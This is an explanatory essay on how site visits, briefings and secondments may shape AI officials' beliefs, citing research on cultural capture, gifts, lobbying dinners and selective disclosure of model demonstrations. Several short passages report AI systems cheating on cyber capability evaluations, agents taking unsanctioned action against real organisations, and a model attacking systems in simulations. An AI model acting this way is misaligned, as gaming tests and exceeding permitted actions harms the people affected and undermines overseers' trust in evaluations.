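# How lab visits, briefings and secondments shape what officials believe about AI, and how to protect their judgement

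## Why officials depend on AI developers, and what capture means

Governments are writing policy for general-purpose artificial intelligence, in which a single model can draft a contract, write software and look for security holes in other people's code. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable of these models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

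Officials who make AI policy learn much of what they know about AI from the companies that develop it. They tour the companies' offices, attend private briefings, watch demonstrations and exchange staff. This contact may move officials' beliefs, and then policy, towards the companies' view, even if nobody offers a bribe, lies or intends to mislead. But officials who never spoke to developers would know a good deal less about the technology.

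### The officials and what they must judge

Legislators vote on AI bills that their aides draft and explain. Ministries and White House offices write strategies, orders and guidance, and regulators such as the European Commission enforce the rules. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a study of industry influence in the United States, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) also count courts and individual staffers as policymakers. Including staffers is sensible because an aide who writes a memo can have more influence on policy than the legislator who reads it.

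Some governments have also set up bodies to test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, and it tests leading models before their public release. Its task is to inform governments about what advanced AI can do and the risks it poses.

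The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as a safety institute and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British figure. The center had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that a White House office had asked the center's staff to report to that office informally.

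CAISSI, a small US government office, has to find faults in AI companies' products and also promote them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is "industry's primary point of contact" in the US government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also represents the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. In March, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas under its previous name and put the spread and adoption of AI through the US economy first.

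The government assesses cyber capability through a separate, classified process. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to give the government early access to certain models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified benchmark and decides which models meet it. The government may then have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to selected partners. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that developers can decline.

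All these officials face much the same questions about what the models can do, how dangerous they are and how fast they are improving. These questions are hard to answer even with access to the model. AISI found in 2026 that an AI agent's measured capability changes with the amount of computing power testers allow it, so a single score means little without knowing that amount. In July it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling every few months, and the doubling was speeding up, while legislation usually takes years.

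### What the developers know and the state does not

Nobody can yet fully explain why an AI model produces a given output, but developers do know many things about their models that outsiders don't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, points out that developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development and how a model scored on internal tests. They disclose only part of this. They have some good reasons, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure, but withholding information can also hide bad practice, such as the use of unlicensed data.

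The gap is widest for models that have not been released. Leading companies run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare what outsiders can learn about released and internal models. Once a product is on the market, users complain about it, researchers and competitors examine it, and journalists write about it. Outsiders have none of these sources for a model that only employees use, and such a model may run with fewer safeguards and with permission to change code or launch training runs. Regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) sorts the missing information into four categories: the models' capabilities, how the company uses them, the safety measures around them and who governs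 their use.

The companies also hold most of the records of incidents. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached the systems of other companies. The public account of the breaches came from the two developers. Days after the disclosures, the White House settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). By contrast, AISI's own staff found during a routine cyber evaluation that year that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute could discover and publish this because it was running the models itself.

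New laws narrow the gap only somewhat. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly cover internal use. Kwon and Casper read them as requiring developers to send the state confidential summaries of risk but not the underlying test data, and as creating no independent way to check the summaries. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. A proposed federal act would let regulators demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which company to ask.

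Regulators in other dangerous industries rely less on voluntary disclosure. The US nuclear regulator has inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. So AI officials depend on what companies choose to tell them partly because of the technology and partly because of a choice legislators have made.

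### The case for contact

An official who refused all contact with developers would have to rely on the public record. That record is useful because anyone can buy access to a released model, and some developers publish their models' weights, which lets outsiders study them closely. But AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That is a long delay when capability doubles every few months, and the comparison doesn't cover models that companies haven't released.

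The state also cannot easily build its own leading models. Training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. AISI's whole annual budget would not cover one training run, though the institute also has priority access to British public supercomputers.

Contact with developers has given officials knowledge they could not have had otherwise. AISI has tested frontier companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them, which it could do only with the companies' cooperation. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The report shows that a body close to developers can still publish results that are unwelcome to them.

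Expert staff matter as much as access. AISI's chief technology officer previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Without recruits like these, a testing body would struggle to know what to test. Wei and colleagues list this movement between industry and government, known as the revolving door, as one of the ways industry gains influence. They also call some industry participation in policy inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives regulators visibility and technical expertise.

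Officials face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evidence dilemma". Acting early risks bad policy, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed. The companies with the most to gain or lose from the decision hold much of the evidence that would resolve the dilemma.

### What regulatory capture is

Regulatory capture is the standard term for policy that an industry has shaped to serve its own interests. The economist George Stigler gave the idea its classic form in 1971, concluding that, as a rule, regulation "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated ...". He had in mind established firms that welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out.

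Later scholars widened the idea of capture to cover rules that are too weak, but set stricter conditions for using the word. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited a 2014 volume on preventing capture, apply it only when regulation is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". This definition excludes a single bad rule, and also a series of bad rules that the industry did nothing to bring about. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014), a chapter in that volume, distinguishes strong capture, where regulation harms the public interest, from weak capture, where it still does some good but less than it should.

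Wei and colleagues define capture in AI policy as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The outcome may be in the content of a rule, in how an agency enforces it, or in the institutions themselves, such as an agency with too little money to do its job.

Capture requires both industry influence and harm to the public. If a developer's engineers persuade a ministry to drop a test that does not measure what it is supposed to, industry has influenced policy but the public is better off, so this is not capture. Nor is it capture when a legislature passes a foolish law without any help from companies, even though the public is worse off. A rule that happens to suit a company is weak evidence either way. Someone who alleges capture has to show the harm and then trace it back to the influence, which is usually harder because the relevant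 conversations were private.

The first step is hard in AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that laws written early for a new technology entrench the largest firms and that general law is mostly adequate. Someone who holds that view would most readily suspect capture when a developer lobbies for a licensing scheme. Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional AI Caucus, criticised Executive Order 14409 over what it still allows companies to release. Someone who shares his concern would most readily suspect capture when a developer lobbies against binding rules. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, presents the refusal of "overly burdensome regulation" as a reason for American leadership. Companies also use this disagreement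 to their advantage. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations of capture, since the firms that make them stand to benefit.

Finance went through the same dispute. In the 1990s, while a California customer was suing Citibank over credit card late fees, the federal bank regulator issued a rule that helped the bank win. The rule looks like capture, but Kwak notes that one could argue in good faith that freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules would make credit cheaper. Even the 2007–2008 crisis does not prove that the earlier deregulation was unreasonable given what officials knew, since reasonable decisions can turn out badly. Kwak responds by asking how the industry's view came to prevail so regularly. That question suits AI because investigators can study how officials came to hold a belief while people still disagree about whether it is correct.

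### Reward, information and culture

The oldest explanation of capture is that officials or their agencies gain materially by favouring the industry. Bribery is the crudest form, but Kwak lists others. An agency may depend on fees from the firms it supervises, firms may support legislators who then put pressure on the agency, and an official may hope for a better-paid job in the industry. Before the financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision seems to have courted fee-paying banks by promising lax oversight. AISI and CAISI are publicly funded, so they face less pressure of this kind, but their officials may still hope for jobs at AI developers.

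Interest groups can capture an agency through the information its officials see, without offering any reward. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner coined "information capture" for cases where interest groups bury an agency in complex submissions that it must by law consider. Wei and colleagues extend the idea to firms that withhold facts, share them selectively or set the terms in which officials discuss a problem. Even an agency acting in good faith may lack the means to check what it hears. So far there is little evidence of such flooding in AI policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 US policy proposals and requests for information related to AI. After adjusting for length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research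 and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. However, it measured only what people put on the public record, which leaves out private meetings.

Cultural capture is influence on what officials believe through shared identity, the industry's status or personal relationships. Officials captured in this way have sincerely come to see the world as the industry does, and would give the same advice even if nobody offered them a job or sent them a document. This makes cultural capture the hardest form to prove and the one that ordinary ethics rules, which focus on gifts and payments, are least likely to catch.

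Three access-based channels, which influence officials through contact rather than money or votes, matter most here. On a site visit, officials go to a developer's premises to meet staff and see the work. In a briefing, a developer's staff explain a model or a risk to officials, usually in private and often with a live demonstration. In a secondment, a company's employee works temporarily in a public body, or a public employee in a company, and is expected to return.

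## How identity, status and relationships change judgement

Older theories of capture assume that officials either pursue their own gain or act on policy views they have reasoned their way to. Kwak thinks officials also judge an argument partly by who is making it. In his account, they lean towards a position when they see its advocates as part of their own group, as higher in status, or as members of their own social circle.

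These influences often occur together. Kwak imagines an agency employee meeting a bank's lawyer who went to the same law school, earns several times as much and sends her children to the same school as his. But the employee could identify firmly as a civil servant, be unimpressed by the lawyer's salary, and still find it awkward to oppose someone he meets at the school gate.

Kwak expects these influences to matter more when an issue is complex and the agency has little capacity to analyse it. Officials who can't judge a question on its merits rely on proxies, such as their trust in the speaker or the speaker's credentials. This is often sensible, since a minister with no training in machine learning has to trust somebody, but it goes wrong when the proxy has no bearing on whether the speaker is right.

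### Identity

People favour members of their own group even when the group means almost nothing. *Group Identity and Social Preferences* (Chen and Li, 2009) reports a laboratory experiment that gave participants a group identity, then measured how they shared money and responded to the way others treated them. Participants matched with someone from their own group showed 47 per cent more charity and 93 per cent less envy. They were also 19 per cent more likely to reward good behaviour and 13 per cent less likely to punish bad behaviour, which is the result closest to a regulator's job.

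The effect also appears outside the laboratory. Goette, Huffman and Meier (2006), in *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, studied Swiss Army officer trainees whom the army had assigned to platoons at random for four weeks. In the third week the trainees played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate. They cooperated more with members of their own platoon. In a later study, Goette, Huffman and Meier found stronger favouritism in groups whose members had spent time together than in groups that existed in name only.

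These experiments measure generosity and cooperation, not belief. Kwak argues that trust connects group membership to belief, because other experiments find that people trust members of their own group more, and an official who trusts one side more will give its evidence more weight. That is plausible, but none of these games tests it.

Everyone belongs to several groups, and the setting affects which one comes to mind. A policy aide with a computer science degree might spend a day at a developer's offices among engineers of her own age who talk as she does. There she may think of herself as one of the technical people, while in her own office she thinks of herself as working for the public. This can matter even if she doesn't change her mind about any policy, because she may now find the engineers' estimate of a risk more believable than the same estimate from a campaigner.

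### Status

People treat those of high status better and also copy them. Kwak suggests that people may defer to high-status people as though their behaviour were an instruction, or may hope to gain some status themselves by acting the same way. Status also carries over into matters where it is irrelevant. Kwak cites an anthropological account of a community in which great turtle hunters get a better hearing on public affairs than others.

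Sheryl Ball and Catherine Eckel tested this in 1998 with a trivia quiz. They told participants that the quiz would sort them into "stars" and "no-stars", although the sorting was effectively random. The participants then played an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Stars received better offers. Kwak allows that proposers may have thought people who are good at quizzes deserve more, but high-status players also did better in market experiments where everyone could see that status had been assigned by chance.

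People can make someone a better offer without changing their own opinions. An experiment by Eckel and Rick Wilson comes closer to showing a change of opinion. In a repeated game, participants were more likely to act on a signal from a high-status player than from a low-status one.

On a lab visit, an official might spend an hour with a famous chief executive, or see a demonstration by a scientist whose papers they studied at university. Officials have good reason to defer to such high-status people about how a model works, but much less reason to defer to them about employment policy or liability law. The turtle hunters are a useful warning against doing so. An official may also adopt a view because it marks them out as an insider. Kwak argues that financial regulators gained some prestige by subscribing to the newest financial theories.

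### Relationships

People care what others think of them, especially people they will see again. In a trust game that Steven Tadelis ran, participants cooperated less often when their partners could not see what they had done. The game shuffled the pairs at random, so nobody could profit from a good reputation. The participants seem to have just disliked looking bad. Enrico Moretti and Alexandre Mas found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when more productive cashiers were directly behind them and could watch them work, but only if their shifts overlapped a good deal.

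The blogger Steve Randy Waldman described this effect after a meeting with senior US Treasury officials in November 2009. He had criticised some of their policies, but he left more sympathetic to the officials and wrote that he had "been corrupted, a little". Kwak went to a similar meeting some months later and noted that the only material benefit was cookies.

An official who takes regular briefings from a developer's safety team is in a similar position. She may eventually have to tell people she likes that their evidence is thin, knowing that she will see them again next month. A single tour creates little of this pressure, monthly calls create more, and a secondment creates a great deal.

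Any group could build such relationships, including consumer and civil liberties groups, but companies can more easily afford to keep meeting officials. In early 2011 the head of the US derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

### How well frontier AI fits the theory

Kwak expects cultural capture to be strong when officials and industry representatives are alike and have many social ties to each other, when the industry has high status and a social purpose that officials can share, and when the issues are technical enough to obscure who gains from which policy. He drew these conditions from finance. During the Obama administration, he told ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that technology probably fitted too, because people saw it as the future and laypeople tend to accept what they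 hear about technical subjects.

Frontier AI most clearly meets the condition of technical complexity, because even specialists struggle to measure what a model can do. Kwak adds that rapid innovation before the financial crisis forced regulators to decide about new products with little guidance from statutes or precedent. AI officials are usually in the same position. AISI's technical staff can check some of what they hear, but few legislators have anyone who can do this for them.

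AISI's senior researchers came from the same companies and universities as the people whose models they test, while most legislators and aides did not. But a shared background doesn't determine how people see their jobs. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the US Environmental Protection Agency, many of whom join because they want to protect the environment and so do not see themselves as the industry's partners. AISI recruits people to study the dangers of AI and looks more like the environmental agency, and its unwelcome findings about GPT-6 Astra are consistent with that. The American testing center at NIST, which has a duty to promote the country's AI as well as test it, looks more like the bank regulators before 2007, who, according to Kwak, felt they shared a goal with the banks.

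The AI industry has a purpose that officials can share. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and officials who want their country to lead in AI can easily see AI developers as national champions. During the housing boom, the shared purpose was home ownership. Subprime lending appeared to extend it, which pleased both the Clinton and the Bush administrations.

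Frontier AI developers have high status, as bankers did, but dissenters in AI are less isolated than those in finance were. Bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of Nobel laureates in economics. AI developers have wealth too, and two Google DeepMind scientists, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. When the economist Raghuram Rajan warned in 2005 that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable, prominent economists criticised him and the Federal Reserve did not change course. In AI, some of the most eminent people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, warn publicly about its dangers, so an official impressed by eminence will feel pulled both ways.

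In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An official who defers to them could therefore come to favour strict rules as easily as lax ones, though strict rules may also suit the largest companies.

Social ties are the hardest condition to assess because hardly anyone collects data on them. Former colleagues who now work in government and at a developer have ties whether or not either wants another job. Distance limits ties in the United States, where most of the leading developers are around San Francisco and most federal officials are not. It limits them less in London, where Google DeepMind and AISI are both based.

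Kwak told ProMarket that technology companies often face organised opponents, as they did when telecoms companies fought them over net neutrality, while the housing boom had no comparable opponents. AI developers face publishers and artists over training data. But in disputes over whether an unreleased model is dangerous, the developers' critics have less money and usually no access to the model. Kwak also expects industries to rely more on cultural influence where law and public scrutiny make bribery difficult. If he is right, strict rules on gifts and payments will make contact with officials more important to companies.

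Together, Kwak's conditions give good reason to expect cultural influence on AI officials, especially on legislators and on agencies that also promote the industry, but they do not show that it has happened. Kwak drew them from his reading of finance and a few other fields, and nobody has tested whether industries that meet more of them get what they want from officials more often.

### Dinners and briefings

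Experiments with real legislators come closer to policy decisions than games with students do. In *Social Lobbying* (2022), Christian Grose, Pamela Lopez, Sara Sadhwani and Antoine Yoshinaka worked with a lobbying firm that randomly divided the members of the California legislature into three groups. The firm asked one group for meetings in their offices, asked another for meetings in a local restaurant, and left the third alone. In both settings, the lobbyist asked legislators to support the same state policy and say so on social media.

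Legislators in the restaurant group expressed support more often than those in either other group. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want*, the authors' summary in Good Authority, puts the difference at more than 25 percentage points. Restaurant meetings worked least well on legislators whose politics were far from the interest group's. The authors also surveyed registered lobbyists in ten states, and 90 per cent of the 316 respondents had lobbied legislators in at least one social setting.

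The size of the effect is uncertain. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports that the same experiment raised support by 12 points. The estimates may differ because some legislators declined the invitation, so the effect looks smaller when everyone invited is counted, not just those who came. Either way, the experiment tested one firm making one request in one legislature of 120 members.

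Camp and his colleagues ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018, with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, and found no effect. In one, a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed legislators in their offices about pending bills. He met 22 of the 24 assigned to him, and they were no more likely to co-sponsor the bills than legislators who had no briefing. In the others, lobbyists for colleges sent legislators research or economic forecasts by email, and in one case also by post, and asked them to tweet their support for the colleges' funding. Hardly any did, whether or not they had received the material.

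In the veterans experiment, a legislative staffer also gave the same information to other legislators. Those legislators co-sponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills he briefed them on, compared with 16.3 per cent for legislators without a briefing. Much of that gap arose because he happened to cover more of the popular bills. After adjustment it shrank to four points, too small to distinguish from no effect. Camp and his colleagues read the results as a sign that legislators are wary of information from lobbyists and trust nonpartisan staff more, but the adjusted figure only weakly supports the claim about staff.

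The two sets of results are compatible, since office lobbying had no effect in California either. Interested parties seem to change few public positions by presenting facts in a formal setting, but may change some over a meal. This is mildly reassuring about briefings, because officials appear to give less weight to what they hear from people with an obvious stake. But a safety researcher explaining a model at a developer's briefing looks like an expert rather than a lobbyist, so officials may well not be as sceptical.

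Neither study measured what the legislators believed. Posting on social media takes little effort, and the California legislators who responded best already sympathised with the cause, so the dinners may have prompted them to announce views they already held. Officials who evaluate models or draft guidance also work differently from legislators. They write for colleagues who check their reasoning, which should weaken the effect of any one dinner, but they deal with the same companies for years, which should strengthen it.

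### Gifts

A dinner combines company, attention and something free. *You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2012) tested the effect of the free thing separately. In the experiment, a decision maker had to buy one of two products for a client and earned the same wage whichever she chose. The products were lotteries that paid one of two amounts with equal chances. Before the choice, one of the two producers could give her a small sum of money. He had to decide before learning how good his product was, so the gift told her nothing about it. The players were anonymous and changed partners after every round, so the gift could not lead to a future reward.

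Decision makers chose the gift giver's product twice as often as when no gifts were possible. Even when that product was plainly the worse of the two, almost half chose it, compared with fewer than 10 per cent without gifts. The decision makers knew the giver wanted to influence them. They could accurately estimate how often their own choices matched the client's interest, although they thought other people were more susceptible than they were.

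Decision makers repaid gifts more readily with someone else's money. When they bought for themselves, the gift had a smaller effect, and none if the giver's product was much worse. They also punished producers who could have given a gift but did not. Fewer than 60 per cent chose such a producer's product even when it was better, compared with over 90 per cent without gifts. Telling the client about the gift and the choice made no difference. Tripling the gift reduced the share of choices in the giver's favour from 68 per cent to 50. *You Owe Me* (2017), the published version, concludes that disclosure and limits on gift size "may be ineffective".

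*You owe me* (American Economic Association, 2017) studied 740 undergraduates in Munich. They had no professional training in resisting gifts, no supervisor and no career at stake, so the experiment probably overstates how much a gift such as a coffee mug would influence a trained official. But officials and companies have continuing relationships, which the experiment deliberately excluded and which could add to the sense of obligation.

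The closest parallel in AI policy may be access. A developer that offers an official an early look at a model has done her a favour, and the public bears any harm if she returns it. If the Munich results carry over, she will also think worse of a company that could have made the same offer and didn't. She would have some justification, since refusing access can be a sign that a company has something to hide. Access also contains real information, which makes it harder to analyse than a gift of money.

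### Industry-paid meals

The largest body of evidence from working life concerns doctors, because US public records show both what drug companies pay them and what they prescribe. DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries*, examined 279,669 physicians and 63,524 payments connected with four brand-name drugs. Almost all the payments were meals, worth less than $20 on average. Among doctors who had received a single meal promoting a drug, the odds of prescribing it over its alternatives were 18 per cent higher for a cholesterol drug, 52 and 70 per cent higher for two blood pressure drugs, and slightly more than double for an antidepressant. Doctors who received more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs still more.

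DeJong and colleagues state that this is an association, not proof of cause. Sales representatives might simply take their best customers to lunch. Two later studies address that problem. *Drug Firms' Payments and Physicians' Prescribing Behavior in Medicare Part D* (Carey, Lieber and Miller, 2021) found that prescribing rose in the months just after a payment, and that prescribing by paid and unpaid doctors had not been diverging beforehand. *No Free Lunch?* (Grennan, Myers and colleagues, 2024) used the fact that when a teaching hospital restricts such payments, companies also buy fewer meals for independent doctors nearby. It estimated that meals raised prescribing of the promoted statins, a class of cholesterol drug, by 34 per cent for the average doctor.

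Doctors varied widely around that average. Some responded about twice as strongly, and others hardly at all. The companies seemed to know which doctors would respond, and directed their meals at responsive doctors who had many patients and would otherwise have prescribed relatively little of the company's drug. If AI developers choose their guests as carefully, a study of the officials who attended would overstate how easily contact sways officials in general, while a study of the average official would understate its effect on those the developers invite.

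Influence did not necessarily harm patients. Carey and colleagues found that payments left the quality of the drugs doctors prescribed largely unchanged. Grennan and colleagues concluded that meals probably benefited patients in the case of statins, because doctors prescribe too few of them, although the meals also moved patients from cheap generics to expensive brands. Similarly, officials who underestimate how fast AI models are improving might judge better after a lunch with the people building them, even if the lunch rather than the argument persuaded them.

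The medical evidence is also less uniform than its best-known results suggest. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a systematic review, describes doctors who prescribed about three times as much of two drugs after an all-expenses-paid symposium and insisted that the trip had not affected them. But it also reports no significant link between attending industry lunches or dinners and asking a hospital to stock the company's drug. Such a request resembles a policy decision more closely than a prescription does, because it is a single choice that colleagues review. A doctor makes thousands of prescribing choices between similar products, so even a slight preference shows up in the totals. Officials make few decisions, usually jointly, and the options differ more.

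### Telling capture from persuasion

Kwak's critics ask how anyone could know that cultural capture has taken place. An official who agrees with a company after a visit may have heard a good argument, or may have agreed all along. Both explanations have plenty of support in finance. Academic economists gave officials respectable reasons to trust free markets, and presidents from Reagan onwards appointed people who favoured deregulation well before they dealt with banks as regulators.

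Kwak accepts most of this. In his chapter he writes that it will usually be impossible to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, since people can always give several reasons for what they believe. He also argues that identity, status and friendship are permanent features of human life, so they cannot by themselves explain why regulators favoured banks more in some decades than in others. He explains the variation by things that did change, such as the growing complexity of finance and the widening pay gap between bankers and regulators.

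Kwak replies that a cause can matter even if nobody can isolate it. Rules that guard only against bribery and similar conduct leave every other kind of influence open to companies, which have an obvious interest in using it. A government might reasonably decide not to worry about this, but Kwak thinks it should decide that consciously. This is a good argument for paying attention, but a weaker one for any particular restriction, because restrictions on contact have drawbacks too.

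Kwak conceded more in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), writing "I completely concede the identification problem" and noting that regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes and that data on social ties hardly exist. He still thought the evidence was occasionally unmistakable. His example was an email in which an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission, discussing whom to charge over a Goldman Sachs investment, showed sympathy for defendants as "good people who have done one bad thing". Even this email is ambiguous, because a prosecutor might reasonably favour leniency towards first offenders with whom he has nothing in common, and Kwak himself allowed that the agency might have lost the broader case.

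Random assignment removes some of this difficulty. The California legislators heard the same request in both settings, so a better argument cannot explain why the restaurant worked. The authors suggest several possible reasons, not all of them troubling. A legislator at dinner may be in a better mood or feel warmer towards the lobbyist. She may also be interrupted less and listen more carefully, in which case the dinner gave honest persuasion a fairer chance. Malmendier and Schmidt's experiment isolates the effect of a gift better, because their gift came with no argument, but it is also further from anything officials do.

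The evidence supports claims about averages much better than claims about any one person. Small favours and sociable settings can change what people do when the facts before them stay the same, and people can respond even when they recognise the attempt to influence them. It is still an open question whether such contact changes the considered beliefs of technically trained officials, and it would be unfair to accuse a particular official of cultural capture because she toured a developer's offices and came back impressed.

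A government could run its own experiment. It could randomly assign officials due to learn about a model either to visit the developer or to hear the same material from a government scientist, and ask both groups the same questions before and afterwards. If the visitors came back more favourable to the company on matters the material did not cover, such as how far to trust its promises, better information would be an unlikely explanation.

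## How a true demonstration can mislead

An official who accepts no gifts and has no friends in the industry can still leave a developer's demonstration believing something false, even though everything she saw was real. The usual reason is selective disclosure, which means choosing which true evidence to show. This doesn't require bad faith, because staff preparing a demonstration for a minister will naturally try a few tasks beforehand and keep one that works.

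### A success picked from ten attempts

Suppose a developer is going to show an official a model trying to fix a bug in a large program. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is strong, meaning that it succeeds in 90 per cent of attempts, and an 80 per cent chance that it is weak and succeeds in 30 per cent. The developer shows her one attempt, and the model succeeds.

If the developer chose that attempt at random, Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives her new belief. She takes the probability that the model is strong and succeeds, and divides it by the total probability of a success:

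(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Her 20 per cent should rise to about 43 per cent.

Now suppose that the developer's staff ran the task ten times and played her a recording of one success. A strong model will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten attempts. A weak model fails all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent, so 97 per cent of the time it also gives the staff a success to show. The sum becomes:

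(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.97) ≈ 0.205

Her belief should hardly move, because she would almost certainly have seen a success even if the model were weak.

An official who doesn't know about the other nine attempts will treat the success she saw as the only attempt. She will think the model about twice as likely to be strong as she should, and will put the chance that the next attempt succeeds at 56 per cent instead of 42. More demonstrations like this make the mistake worse. If she sees successes on three such tasks, each picked from ten attempts, she will be 87 per cent confident that the model is strong when the evidence justifies 21 per cent.

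The staff know far more than they have shown. If they had reported nine successes in ten attempts, she could have been more than 99 per cent sure that the model was strong, and if they had reported three, practically certain that it was weak.

The recording proves that the model can do the task at least once. That may be what matters to an official worried about misuse, because a criminal can also try ten times and keep the best result. A hand-picked success is therefore good evidence that a dangerous ability exists, but poor evidence that the model will do a useful job reliably.

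### Leaving out the dangerous results

Selection can also make a model look safer than it is. Suppose the task is to break into a protected network, the official starts with the same beliefs, and the developer wants to reassure her, so it shows her a failure. A strong model fails 10 per cent of the time and a weak one 70 per cent. If the developer chose the attempt at random, her estimate that the model is strong should fall from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent:

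(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.02 / 0.58 ≈ 0.03

But a strong model has a 65 per cent chance of failing at least once in ten attempts. If the staff picked the failure from ten attempts, her estimate should fall only to 14 per cent, and if they picked it from fifty, her estimate should barely fall.

Ten attempts by a weak model will nearly always include both successes and failures. A developer could show a recording of a success to the ministry that promotes AI and a recording of a failure to the agency that worries about hacking, and both would be genuine.

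A model can also look safe because testers didn't push it very hard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), a review of developers' reports on chemical and biological tests, notes that scores depend on how testers prompt the model and sample its answers, as well as on computing power. It found that developers varied considerably in what they reported. Some of the gaps may be justified, since a detailed account of a biological test could help someone do harm, but they leave readers unable to tell whether the model is harmless or the test was weak.

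### Why scepticism is not enough

According to a well-known argument, selective disclosure should fail to hide anything from a sufficiently suspicious audience. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman or a regulated firm that can withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Suppose that models score from 1 to 10 on a safety test, with every score equally likely, and that all developers keep their scores secret. Officials will assume an average score of 5.5, so any developer with a 6 or more gains by publishing. Officials then know that a silent developer has 5 or less, and assume 3 on average, so those with a 4 or 5 publish too. This continues until only developers with the lowest score stay silent, and officials can infer that score from their silence.

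The argument works only if the audience can tell that a developer is withholding something. In the example, officials know that every developer has a score, but in practice they rarely know which tests a developer has run. If a company doesn't mention biological weapons, it may be hiding an alarming result, or nobody may have run the test. An official who assumed the worst about every test she could imagine would conclude that all models were catastrophic, so she can't infer a bad result from silence, as the argument requires. Milgrom recognised this limit, and noted that his basic model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

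He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then shows her the few most favourable ones, and she assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one she saw. She isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from the full record.

Real audiences are less careful than that. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that closely resembles the example of the ten attempts. A computer chose a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. In the red urn 45 per cent of the balls carried the letter A, and in the yellow urn 10 per cent did. One player, the sender, saw the colour and some balls from the urn, and could show one ball to a second player, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, whatever the true colour, while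 the second player earned more by being accurate.

When the sender had only one ball and it was an A, the second players put the chance of a red urn at 82 per cent on average, which is what Bayes's rule gives. When the sender could choose from 50 balls and showed an A, their average answer was 64 per cent. It should have been close to 50, because even a yellow urn yields at least one A in 50 draws more than 99 per cent of the time. So the players understood that they were seeing chosen evidence, but did not discount it enough. In another version, where the sender could show three balls, the correlation between the players' estimates and the truth was 0.59 when the sender had only those three, and 0.15 when the sender had picked them from 50.

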